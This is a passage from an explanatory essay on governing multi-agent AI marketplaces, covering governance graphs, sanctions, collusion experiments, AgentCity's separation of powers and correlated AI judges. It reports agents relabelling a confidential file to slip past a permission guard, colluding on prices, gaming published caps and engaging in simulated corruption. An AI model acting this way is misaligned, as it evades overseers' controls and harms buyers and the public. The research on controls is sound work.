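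Price-fixing is harder to prevent. Two suppliers may charge the same price because they have the same costs, so software that blocked equal prices would also block honest trade. Someone has to watch prices for weeks to detect price-fixing, and by then only a sanction is possible. Prompts suit decisions that need judgement and do little harm if they go wrong, such as when to chase a late order.

Ghoroghi suggests blocking an act when the harm would be immediate, the people harmed could not renegotiate, and software can check for the harm in time. In a worked example, an agent offers to reduce an office's cooling on a hot afternoon for payment from the electricity grid, but no occupied room may exceed 28°C. The agent's first plan would bring the top floor to a predicted 27.5°C. Because the prediction could be wrong by 1.2 degrees, the software treats it as 28.7°C and refuses. A gentler plan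 peaks at 26.7°C, or 27.9°C with the margin, and the software accepts it 47 seconds after the grid's request. The building's carbon emissions are only audited afterwards, because one afternoon's emissions are small and hard to predict.

Prompts can work very well, though. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) gave an agent a confidential file and a choice between a specialist in its own organisation and a better one outside it. The outside specialist could normally receive the file only after approval. The table shows how often the agent broke this restriction in 384 runs under each of four arrangements.

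| Arrangement | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| No rule | 46 |
| Detailed prompt | 0 |
| Software that checks the file's current permission | 22 |
| Software that checks the original restriction | 0 |

In all 22 failures of the first software guard, the agent relabelled or otherwise altered the file, which changed its permission from "forbidden" to "allowed", and then sent it out. X had built this loophole on purpose, but nobody told the agents to look for it. One of the four models, DeepSeek V3.2, accounted for 18 of the 22 failures. Making a rule impossible to edit is therefore not enough if an agent can edit the record that the rule depends on.

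The detailed prompt and the better guard both resulted in zero violations. No agent given the prompt tried to send the file out improperly, whereas agents under the guard tried in 51 runs. The software stopped them each time, and in 44 of those runs they went on to finish the job in a permitted way. The guard should keep working if a firm switches to a less obedient model, while the prompt might not. The comparison somewhat favours the prompt, because it explained that relabelling a file does not lift the restriction and the first guard's instructions did not. Zero violations in 384 runs is compatible with a true rate of almost 1%, which would mean nearly 1,000 breaches on a marketplace that handled 100,000 restricted files.

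### How a governance graph works

Pierucci and colleagues concentrate on sanctions. They borrow a distinction between norms and rules that Ostrom drew with Sue Crawford, another political scientist. A norm states who must do what and when, and a rule adds an "or else", meaning a penalty for breaking it. A prompt usually supplies only a norm. A governance graph adds the penalty and keeps it outside the agent, where the agent's reasoning cannot alter it.

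The graph consists of states that an agent can be in and permitted moves between them. A small one for the marketplace could enforce the rule that suppliers deliver within five days:

Active → Warned → Fined → Suspended

| State | What the agent can do | What moves it to the next state | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Trade normally | Three late deliveries in 30 days | None needed |
| Warned | Trade, with a notice beside its listings | Two more late deliveries in 30 days | To Active after 30 days without a late delivery |
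| Fined | Trade, but pay the buyer 10% of the price of each late order | Two more late deliveries in 30 days | To Active after 30 days without a late delivery |
| Suspended | Complete existing orders but take no new ones | None | To Warned after 14 days |

Suppose that in March a supplier's agent delivers three orders late. A program that Pierucci and colleagues call the Oracle reads the delivery receipts and opens a case that cites the rule and the three receipts. A second program, the Controller, checks that the agent is Active and that the graph allows a move from Active to Warned. It then makes the move and puts the notice beside the agent's listings. It could not suspend the agent straight away, because the graph does not allow that move. If the agent delivers everything on time for the next 30 days, the Controller returns it to Active.

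The Controller records every step in a log that it can add to but not edit. If one of the March receipts turns out to be wrong, the Controller adds the correction as a new entry and the mistaken warning stays visible. The marketplace publishes the whole graph in a file called a manifest, along with a short code, called a digital fingerprint, computed from the file's contents. Changing the fine from 10% to 5% would change the fingerprint. Since each log entry includes the fingerprint, an auditor can tell which version of the rules applied on a given day. An operator with full control of the computers could still replace both the manifest and the log, so somebody else needs to keep copies.

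A graph with only two states, Active and Suspended, needs about three settings, while the four-state version needs at least 18. But the two-state graph punishes a small pricing error and a deliberate cartel equally. Pierucci and colleagues recommend the smallest graph that is adequate, because each extra state or setting could give agents another loophole.

They also argue that graphs make large societies easier to check. Testing how agents behave together means looking at every pair, which is 4,950 pairs for 100 agents, while the graph stays the same size however many agents join. This seems too optimistic, because the graph works only if its sanctions outweigh what agents can gain by breaking the rules, and a hundred suppliers acting together might gain far more than two.

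### The Cournot market experiment

In a companion paper, Pierucci and colleagues tested a governance graph on collusion. They used a Cournot market, in which firms decide how much to produce and the price depends on the total. There were two firms and two products, as in an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues. In that experiment, each firm could make up to 100 units a round. One product cost it $40 a unit and the other $50, and in the version that produced the clearest collusion, each firm's cheap product was the other's expensive one. The price of each product was

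price = 100 − (total quantity ÷ 2)

With these numbers, competing firms would each make about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for them to make and 27 of the other. Both products would sell for about $63, and each firm would earn about $1,444 a round. If each firm instead made 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the price would rise to $70 and each would earn $1,800. This is called market division, and firms can arrive at it without communicating.

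The agents could not send each other messages. Each saw up to 30 rounds of prices, quantities, profits and market shares, kept notes for itself, and had instructions to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The experiment compared three conditions:

- With no governance, the agents had no rule against collusion.
- With a written prohibition, the prompt banned collusion, market division and holding back output, and warned that someone might be monitoring. An agent that ignored it faced no penalty.
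- With an enforced institution, a governance graph moved firms from Active to Warning, Fined and Suspended. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm could produce nothing for a set number of rounds. Each agent also got a notice every round with its own status, the other firm's status and advice on how to recover.

The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played against a copy of itself and against the other two, which made six pairings. With 15 runs per pairing, each condition had 90 runs.

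The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl index for each product, and specialisation by how unevenly a firm divided its output between the two products. They expressed both as an excess over the competitive outcome. In the example above, the Herfindahl index is 0.54 under competition and 1 under full market division, an excess of 0.86. They combined the two measures into a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). Either a concentration excess above 0.80 or a specialisation excess above 1.50 was enough for tier 4.

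| Measure | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforced institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Concentration excess | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Specialisation excess (the more specialised firm) | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The institution had a large effect on the average tier, with a Cohen's d of 1.28 against no governance and 1.21 against the written prohibition. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Against no governance, Cohen's d was 1.05 for concentration and 1.51 for specialisation. The average tier fell in all six pairings (p = 0.031, the lowest value possible for this kind of test with six pairings). Under the written prohibition, Grok-4 Fast colluded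 less, with its average tier falling from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more, with its average tier rising from 2.93 to 3.60.

The institution often had to punish agents. Over the 90 runs, it issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs had none of these. If the threat of fines had been enough to deter the agents, the institution would have imposed few. Many agents seem to have changed their behavior only after a penalty, or after reading the advice that came with it.

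The result is harder to interpret because firms in trouble received notices advising them to "Diversify across commodities", which is almost exactly what the experiment then measured. An agent could follow this advice, meet the program's requirements and still keep prices high by making less of both products. Average total profit fell from $79,829 to $66,815, but part of that fall came from the fines, so it does not show that buyers paid less. A fourth condition, with the same notices but no fines, would help separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice.

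*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) provides some evidence that penalties reduce collusion even when they aren't explained to the agents. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices, which were scored on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The index averaged 0.569 with no regulator, 0.242 with a warning in the prompt, and 0.080 when a regulator deducted damages from the agents' profits without telling them how or why. But each version was run only seven times, and a different prompt, which reminded agents that lower prices usually sell more, brought the index to −0.166, below the competitive price, with no regulator. How a firm instructs its own agent can therefore matter as much as a regulator's penalties.

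Small fines may achieve little. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested fines set by a small DeepSeek model on two agents running on the same model. The fines came to a few percent of profit, and the agents' excess profit fell only from 44% to 39% of what a perfect cartel would earn. Telling the agents to avoid collusion backfired, as their average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90 while their profits fell. OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions, so written prohibitions may have failed partly because the DeepSeek model was weak.

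### When a sanction deters

A purely self-interested agent will obey a rule if it expects to lose more by breaking it than it would gain:

chance of detection × sanction > gain

If an agent can gain 100 by breaking a rule and has a 20% chance of getting caught, the sanction must exceed 500 to deter it. If the agent has only 200 to lose, the chance of detection must exceed 50%. The sanction includes everything the agent would lose, such as profits missed during a suspension.

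The size of the fines probably mattered because the expected fine had to outweigh the gain from collusion. In the Cournot market, each firm gained about $356 a round by dividing the market. The lowest fine, 35% of $1,800, is $630, so it would deter a firm that had at least a 57% chance of getting caught. The highest fine, $1,800, would deter a firm with only about a 20% chance. A fine of 5% would be $90, which would not deter any firm even if detection were certain.

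The gain also grows with each undetected round. After ten, it would be about $3,560, nearly twice the largest fine for a single round. Garra draws on the economist Joseph Harrington's theory of cartels. In that theory, a fixed fine doesn't affect the price that a lasting cartel eventually settles on, because the fine is the same however much the cartel overcharges, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price.

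The chance of detection also depends on the offence. Ruan and Zhang estimate that the simplest checks in their design would almost never catch an agent that manipulates the timing of its work, while the strictest would catch it over 90% of the time. A sanction based on the average detection rate would leave the offences that are hardest to detect profitable.

### Where sanctions break down

The deterrence condition assumes that the agent cares about losing. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept breaking the rules. Its instructions were to create conflict, and its reasoning treated a report against it as more conflict. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found a milder version of the problem. When players could punish one another, people contributed about twelve tokens more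 in the final round, but AI agents contributed slightly less.

Sanctions on the principal should work better, since the principal can rewrite the instructions or replace the agent. But a firm may treat a fine as a cost of doing business. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites a study of daycare centres where a fine for late pickups made parents late more often, because they saw it as the price of extra time. Even if the hospital group needs gloves urgently, a supplier might pay a 10% fine on several late orders to serve a better-paying customer first.

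A fine won't deter an agent or company with nothing to lose, so it helps to require a deposit. In the simulations in *Breaking the Secret* (2026), agents always colluded when they had no deposit at stake, but in most settings they almost never did when they stood to lose a large enough one. On the marketplace, a $10,000 deposit and a 20% chance of detection would deter offences worth up to $2,000. Preventing more profitable offences would require a larger deposit, better detection or software that blocks them.

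A program cannot check a vague rule, such as a ban on "unfair prices", until someone decides what is unfair. But agents can exploit precise rules. Under the delivery rule above, a supplier could deliver two orders late every 30 days for years without a warning. Publishing a number may also encourage agents to aim for it. In another of X's experiments, software capped requests for computing power at 30 units. Agents that were pursuing the common good and needed less than 30 units asked for exactly 30 in 2 of 256 requests when they did not know the cap, and in 16 of 256 when they did. Ghoroghi proposes publishing the method for setting safety margins but letting the margins themselves vary. Ghoroghi also proposes limiting how many times an agent can resubmit a refused plan, so that it cannot find the exact boundary by trial and error.

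The evidence may be false. A rival could buy from a supplier and falsely report that the goods arrived late, and the Oracle would count that report like any other. *Breaking the Secret* requires accusers to put down a deposit as well, because malicious agents could otherwise make unlimited false reports for free. The marketplace could also require a matching record from the courier, but this would not help if the courier and the rival had the same owner.

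Honest mistakes weaken deterrence as well as harming the innocent. If honest agents face penalties by mistake, obeying the rule no longer keeps an agent safe, and the condition becomes

(chance of penalty if guilty − chance of penalty if innocent) × sanction > gain

If an agent gains 100 by breaking a rule, and the program penalises 20% of violators and 5% of honest agents, the fine must exceed 667 to deter violations, rather than the 500 needed if no honest agents were penalised. Each honest agent can then expect to lose at least 33. Most of those penalised may also be innocent. Suppose 20 of 1,000 suppliers fix prices. The program would catch 4 of them and wrongly penalise 49 of the other 980, so 49 of the 53 penalties would be mistakes. Raising the fine to improve deterrence would take more from each innocent supplier penalised, so it is usually better to improve the evidence first.

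Rules that prevent harmful actions can also block legitimate ones, and these mistakes can be harder to see. Ghoroghi points out that people can measure the result of an action that software wrongly allows, but nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't wrongly refused one. If the payment system blocks a genuine emergency order for gloves, the log will record only that an order exceeded its limit. The hospital group therefore needs a quick way to appeal to someone who can release the order and doesn't work for whoever wrote the limit.

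Finally, some harms cannot be repaired. A fine would not help a patient who caught an infection because a supplier had sold the hospital's gloves to someone else. Removing the offender may not undo the damage either. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports that collusion can continue after one of the colluding agents has been replaced. For the most serious harms, the marketplace should block the act if it can, even if that means refusing some harmless orders.

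### Who can change the rules

A rule that nobody can break gives little protection if someone can quietly change it. Ghoroghi's office has two levels of rules. The tenants' agent may raise the ordinary summer limit of 26°C by up to one degree for a paid event, as long as it logs its consent. Changing the absolute limit of 28°C requires advance notice, the consent of every class of party, and a human's approval. The absolute limit is harder to change because the landlord, the tenants' agent and the grid could otherwise strike a deal at the expense of people who have no part in the bargaining, such as a visitor with a heart condition.

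The marketplace could use three levels:

| What the rule covers | Who must agree to a change | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery deadlines and the size of fines | A majority of member firms | 7 days |
| The governance graph and standards of evidence | Two-thirds of member firms | 30 days |
| Appeals, the log, voting rights and the amendment procedure | A majority of buyers, a majority of suppliers, the operator, and an outside human reviewer | 90 days |

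The top level is the marketplace's constitution. It has to include the amendment procedure, or a bare majority could vote to lower the threshold for constitutional changes and then abolish appeals. Votes should go to independent owners, not agents, for the same reason as the cap on gloves. Agents could draft amendments and explain them to their principals, but no agent should be able to install a new version of the rules.

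Notice periods must give people time to respond, so they must be far longer than the 40-second veto window of July 2026. Thirty days would give the hospital group time to ask a lawyer what a change means, object to it or find another marketplace. Researchers could also use that time to run the new rule on old cases from the log and see which suppliers it would have penalised, though this wouldn't show how the suppliers' agents would have adapted to it.

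Some problems can't wait that long. If someone hijacks 50 purchasing agents at two in the morning, an official on duty should be able to freeze them within minutes. But officials could also use emergency powers to get around the constitution, so those powers need limits. The official might be able to freeze agents but not expel them, and only for 72 hours. A different body would have to approve any extension, and nobody could use an emergency to change the log, the right of appeal or the amendment procedure. Repeat declarations would also need a limit, because otherwise an official could declare a new emergency every three days.

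Freezing everything is not always safe, since hospitals still need supplies. Ghoroghi requires the office to have a safe default schedule for when the software rejects a plan. The marketplace could similarly let existing orders for essential goods go ahead during a freeze. Sometimes no option satisfies every rule. During a heatwave, a broken chiller and a limit on electricity use might make it impossible to keep the office below 28°C. The constitution should specify in advance which rule to relax, because otherwise whoever controls the software at the time will decide.

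### Whether fixed rules preserve mistakes

A rule that is hard to change is also hard to correct. Suppose the marketplace automatically fines suppliers when the Herfindahl index for a product stays above 0.65, and one of the two glove makers has a factory fire. The index rises to 1, and the marketplace fines the other maker because it is the only supplier left. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds can be brittle and that firms may learn to game them.

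The cost of such a mistake depends on how long it lasts. If a bad rule costs suppliers $2,000 a day, seven days' notice before correcting it costs them $14,000, and 90 days' notice costs them $180,000. Suppose that without the longer notice, there would be a 5% chance each year of someone pushing through a change that causes $4 million of harm, an expected loss of $200,000 a year. If the longer notice prevented all of that harm, it would be worth having with one correction a year, when the extra delay would cost $166,000, but not with two, when it would cost $332,000.

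So the objection is strong for thresholds, deadlines and fines, which depend on market conditions and will often need adjusting. It is much weaker for the right of appeal or the ban on editing the log, because people will rarely need to change these in a hurry and can use them to find mistakes in the other rules. A short constitution and reversible penalties also limit the damage. The marketplace could hold disputed fines in a separate account and return them with interest if members later changed the rule. It could not reverse a suspension in the same way, because the supplier's customers might not come back.

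No rule should be impossible to change, or a mistake in it could last as long as the marketplace does. Even a good rule's writers will not foresee every case, as the July agents found when the owner of a shared file was absent. One of them improvised an exception that ended well, but an agent that invents its own exceptions is hard to distinguish from one that is breaking the rules. A rule that is hard to amend should therefore include a way to ask for an exception, with a named person who must reply before the gloves run out.

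## Dividing the power to make, carry out and judge rules

Under separation of powers, different bodies make, carry out and judge rules, and can check one another. Without it, one marketplace operator could easily write a ranking rule that favours its own glove supplier, apply the rule, and then dismiss the hospital group's complaint. Evans and colleagues borrow separation of powers from the founders of the United States and argue that no single concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself.

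It is easy to set up separate bodies of AI agents to make, carry out and judge rules, since a new prompt can turn a trading agent into a judge. Making sure that these bodies restrain one another is much harder.

### When a second agent is a check

Suppose the marketplace adds a second agent to pay suppliers. If either agent can send a payment alone, a thief can choose which one to fool. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) calls this authority replication. Under what it calls authority separation, every payment needs both agents, so the thief has to fool both.

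They took three coding assistants and worked out who had to act together to bring about each of 599 results, such as deleting a file outside the project folder. In the two cautious modes of OpenAI's Codex, the assistant needed a reviewer's consent for 279 of the 597 results it could reach. "Full Access" mode added only two results but let the assistant reach all 599 alone. OpenCode, another assistant, has a planning mode that stops its main agent from editing files directly. The agent could still change files by running commands, so this mode allowed the same 537 results as the ordinary one, and none needed anyone else's consent. A ban on payments by the marketplace's planning agent would be just as ineffective if that agent could tell another one to pay.

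In Google's Gemini CLI, switching on an AI reviewer in the default mode raised the average number of participants who had to act together from 1.86 to 2.84. This average doesn't measure how well participants judge, so a reviewer that approves everything raises it as much as a careful one does.

### AgentCity

Ruan and Zhang have drawn up the most detailed plan for dividing power among agents with different owners. They worry about a society of agents that plans, does and evaluates its own work while no outsider can follow it. In their design, AgentCity, agents make the operating rules, fixed software carries them out, and humans judge. An earlier paper on the same approach, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), models the three branches on the legislature, executive and judiciary of a democratic constitution.

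AgentCity's design relies on people being able to read a rule that an agent has helped to write, even though they cannot reliably read the agent's reasoning. The rules are smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and that anyone can inspect. They come in three tiers.

| Tier | What it covers | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational contracts | The society's purpose, hard limits, membership and the division of powers | Humans, through the judging branch |
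| Meta-contracts | The procedures that each branch must follow | Humans |
| Operational contracts | Particular jobs, with their budgets, deadlines and quality standards | Agents, by vote |

Suppose some agents want a new contract for supplying gloves to three hospitals. At least five agents must sponsor the proposal. The agents see data on past performance, take a straw poll, and hold up to three rounds of discussion in random speaking order. Then they vote. Software tests the winning proposal and rejects it if, for example, it exceeds the budget or breaks the division of powers. A program then checks that every figure in the finished contract matches what the agents approved, and agents bid for the work.

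Each agent has one vote, and at least 60% must take part. Voters rank every option, and the options are then compared in pairs. Suppose nine agents choose a late fee of 5%, 10% or 20%. Four prefer 5%, then 10%; three prefer 20%, then 10%; and two prefer 10%, then 20%. If each agent named only its favourite, 5% would win with four votes. When the options are compared in pairs, 10% wins, because it beats 5% by five to four and 20% by six to three.

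Four built-in "clerk" agents run this process. The Registrar keeps the register of owners, the Speaker runs the discussions, the Regulator supplies evidence and inspects the process, and the Codifier turns an approved proposal into a contract. None of them can vote, but they still have a good deal of influence. A Regulator could swing a vote by leaving one supplier's late deliveries out of the evidence. Ruan and Zhang treat all four clerks as trustworthy and leave corrupt clerks for later work, which is a large omission in a design meant to avoid unchecked power.

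The judges are a panel of at least five people, and nobody connected to an agent in the case may serve. They can freeze work, punish owners and amend the constitution. The power to amend fits badly with the rest of the design, because the people who decide whether someone broke a foundational rule can also rewrite it. The marketplace would do better to leave amendments to the buyers, suppliers and outside reviewer who must already agree to them.

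Judges put down a deposit, which they lose if they take bribes. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough of them would cost 67% to 80% of the value of the work in dispute, so bribery would be unprofitable. This holds only if the briber stands to gain less than the bribes cost. On a $1 million contract with seven judges, each would deposit about $143,000 and bribing five would cost about $714,000, so someone who could take the whole $1 million would still profit.

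AgentCity also assumes that most owners act in good faith. If they do, and each agent answers to its owner, Ruan and Zhang expect the society as a whole to serve human interests. But agents hold the votes, so one owner with enough agents could outvote that majority. Low turnout makes this easier. In a society of 200 agents, a vote is valid if 120 take part, so 61 agents, about 31% of the membership, can decide between two options. Owners acting in good faith may also want things that are bad for outsiders, as when every supplier would prefer a longer delivery deadline. Ruan and Zhang accept that the design has no defence if most agents turn hostile and the judges are also corrupt.

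Ruan and Zhang have pre-registered an experiment, fixing in advance their predictions and the results that would refute them. In the main part, 200 agents work for 200 rounds under four arrangements, from no governance to the full design, with ten runs of each. Halfway through, 15 hostile agents arrive, five of them voting as a bloc, and 20 agents with high reputations leave. They predict that agents will finish at least 80% of their projects under the full design and fewer than 40% with no governance.

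Ruan and Zhang describe the experiment as in progress and report only pilots with five agents each, which showed that the set-up works. AgentCity is therefore still an untested proposal. Even if every prediction comes true, the experiment will not test the role of human judges, because a program with fixed decision rules stands in for them.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes a second untested design, which divides power among layers of a company's software. One layer proposes an action, another decides whether policy allows it, and a third issues permission. A checkpoint then verifies the permission before the action is carried out. Agents can't write the policies that govern them, so they have less say than in AgentCity but fewer ways to abuse their power. Goujon labels nearly all the figures in the book as targets and reports no measurements.

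### Seven historical institutions as teams of agents

Some evidence exists on how an agent group's structure affects its work. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, turned seven historical political institutions into teams of agents. For each institution, they identified an organising principle, mapped how information flowed, and wrote a prompt giving every role its character and limits. In the Tang China team, for example, one agent drafted a plan, another could send it back for revision, and six "ministries" carried it out at the same time.

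The teams and, for comparison, a single agent attempted 23 office tasks, such as managing calendars, drafting emails and summarising data. The table shows their average scores as percentages.

| Institution | How the agents worked | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One agent did everything | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin and Han China | A chain of specialists, with an observer | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
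| Soviet party-state | A longer chain, with no observer | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
| Mongol Empire | The longest chain | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang China | A planner, a reviewer who could demand revisions, and six ministries | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| US federal government | Five review stages, where a rejection could end the task | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| Edo Japan | A coordinator and four independent domains | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
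| Athens | A proposer and seven voters with different political leanings | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

No structure was best for all three models. The Tang team came first with MiniMax and last with Gemini. Fei and colleagues report a gap of over 57 points between the best and worst structures for each model, but the MiniMax figure compares the Tang team with the single agent. Among the seven institutions, the gap for MiniMax was 45 points.

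Some of these differences may be luck, since each model attempted the tasks only once under each structure. With MiniMax and Kimi, the teams also used more computing than the single agent, and the Tang team with MiniMax went through about ten times as much text per task. Extra computing can't be the whole explanation, because the US team used even more than the Tang team and scored less than half as high. With Gemini, the top-scoring Edo team used less computing than the single agent. On a second set of 104 longer tasks, the gaps shrank to between 8 and 12 points, and the Tang team with MiniMax scored 44.9% to the single agent's 45.0%.

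Good task performance in this experiment doesn't show that a team would resist abuse, because no agent had a reason to take a bribe or hide a record. A reviewer could therefore only improve the work or get in the way. The Edo team did best with Gemini even though it had no review stage. A marketplace that copied it might be quick both to fill orders and to pay a dishonest supplier.

### Corruption in three simulated governments

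*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) studied abuse directly. Its agents played institutions such as a treasury, a central bank and a parliament under three stylised structures. The structure labelled "communist" had 21 agents, a concentrated executive and central planning. The "socialist" one had 23 agents, an elected parliament and a mixed economy. The "us_federal" one had 28 agents in separate executive, legislative and judicial branches.

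Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then judged 28,112 segments of the transcripts. A run counted as a failure if at least one segment crossed the threshold. The broadest measure included offences such as blocking audits. A narrower one covered "core corruption", such as bribery, theft and favouritism, and the narrowest covered only severe cases of it. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of runs that failed on each measure, from broadest to narrowest.

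| Model | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "us_federal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88 / 75 / 50 | 30 / 30 / 10 | 75 / 42 / 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 / 10 / 10 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 80 / 60 / 40 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100 / 70 / 60 | 70 / 50 / 30 | 90 / 60 / 50 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100 / 90 / 70 | 100 / 80 / 80 | 90 / 70 / 70 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 / 100 / 80 | 100 / 80 / 50 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

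These labels name bundles of prompts, roles and economic rules invented for a simulation, and Vedanta and Kumaraguru warn that they do not measure real governments. When the researchers removed the labels in extra tests with GPT-5 mini, they saw broadly the same kinds of failure, so the political words alone probably did not cause the results.

The table also doesn't settle whether separation of powers works. The structure with separate branches did worse than the "socialist" one for both Claude and GPT-5 mini, but the "socialist" structure also divided power, among a parliament, a constitutional court and an electoral commission. The structures also differed in their number of agents and in how their economies worked. Any of these differences could explain the result.

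Qwen3.5-4B failed every run under all three structures, even on the measure of severe corruption. The larger Qwen3.5-9B had fewer severe failures under two of the structures, and Claude and GPT-5 mini, which are far more capable than either, had fewer still. These results, from Vedanta and Kumaraguru's own table, don't fit very well with their suggestion that a sufficiently capable model can overwhelm any structure. Something about Qwen3.5-4B itself seems a likelier cause, but the study can't show what it is.

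The samples are small, with 8 to 12 runs for each combination. Claude had no severe failures in ten "socialist" runs, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 31%. The measure is also prone to error, because a run with 150 segments gives the judge 150 chances to raise a false alarm. When people checked a sample of 200 segments, they disagreed with about 18% of the judge's flags, and the judge had missed about a quarter of the cases they found. Longer transcripts could therefore make a structure look more corrupt. Vedanta and Kumaraguru partly acknowledge this weakness.

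### Why branches must fail independently

In each of those runs, the same model played every institution, so a court could easily share the treasury's blind spots.

Suppose agents attempt 1,000 abuses on the marketplace, three reviewers check each one, and any reviewer can block it. Each reviewer misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, the first misses 100, the second misses 10 of those, and the third misses 1 of the 10, so together they miss 0.1%. If the reviewers are copies that make the same errors, they all miss the same 100, and the second and third catch nothing that the first missed.

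Real reviewers will usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose 50 of the abuses would fool any reviewer, and each reviewer also misses 50 of the other 950 at random. Each still misses 10% overall. Three reviewers together would miss just over 50, and a hundred would still miss the 50 that fool everyone, so adding more reviewers soon stops helping.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much AI judges' mistakes overlap. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or neither. For each of 1,000 items, 100 people had already answered, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

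k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could push it above 2.6.

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The full panel got 72.0% of the items right, and its best member alone got 71.8%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

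Using models from different developers helped surprisingly little. The average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth about four to six independent votes on the same kinds of question, so human panels also lose some independence, but less than panels of models.

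Judging whether one sentence follows from another is very different from detecting fraud, and many of the items were ambiguous enough that people disagreed about them. That ambiguity doesn't seem to explain the result, because the nine judges were worth only two votes on a separate test where they chose the better of two answers and the right choice was fixed in advance. *SLMJury* (2026) found much the same with smaller models, where the best jury of three was 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. Models that debated did no better than the strongest debater on its own. Newer models may overlap less, but someone would have to measure that before relying on it.

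A better-known study provides weaker evidence than it appears to. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of different models may therefore be less diverse than it seems.

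In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same request are bound to look alike. They collected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas and found that even these had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, which the original study had treated as convergence. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained. Nobody had collected answers from people for comparison.

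The two groups also disagree about the metaphors. Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues relabelled responses from the original project and found rivers in 90% and weaving in 3%, so the models had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Changing the prompt produced more variety. Neither study reveals much about the marketplace, because two reviewers could both compare time to a river and still catch different frauds. Kohli's measure, overlap in mistakes, is more relevant.

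Giving reviewers different evidence may make them more independent than giving them different models. One could read the supplier's receipts, another could read the courier's records, and a third could be a person who phones the hospital ward to ask whether the gloves arrived. A forged receipt would then fool only the first. The reviewers also need different operators, because a single operator could alter what all of them see.

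### Who gets a vote

Independence matters for rule-makers too. Fortune (2026) reports on simulated societies whose agents could vote on proposals. In the society that ran on Claude, agents cast 332 votes in favour of 58 proposals, an approval rate of 98%. The society that mixed several models had the most disagreement and the most substantive debate. The Claude agents may have made good proposals, but a legislature that approves nearly everything is unlikely to stop a bad proposal.

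Suppose ten suppliers with a total of 60 agents propose a surcharge on urgent orders, and five hospitals with a total of 20 agents oppose it. If each agent has one vote, the surcharge passes by 60 to 20. If each owner has one vote, it passes by 10 to 5. The 50,000 patients who would bear the consequences might well reject it, but they have no vote under either rule.

| Who votes | Main advantage | Who can capture the vote |
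|---|---|---|
| Agents | Votes are quick and cheap | An owner who runs many agents, or the developer of a model that many voters use |
| Owners | Extra agents bring no extra votes | An owner who hides behind several companies, or the largest group of owners with the same interest |
| Affected people | Those who bear the harm have a say | Whoever decides who counts as affected, or a small group that votes when others don't |

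Voting by agent is the easiest to capture. A developer could sway thousands of votes by changing one model, even if every voter had a different and honest owner. AgentCity tries to detect secret blocs by looking for agents whose rankings are unusually similar. But agents on the same model may rank options alike without colluding, so the detector could wrongly flag honest owners. The planned experiment will mainly test it on five agents that submit identical rankings, which Ruan and Zhang admit is the easiest kind of bloc to find. They also concede that every voting rule except dictatorship or random choice leaves some room for tactical voting.

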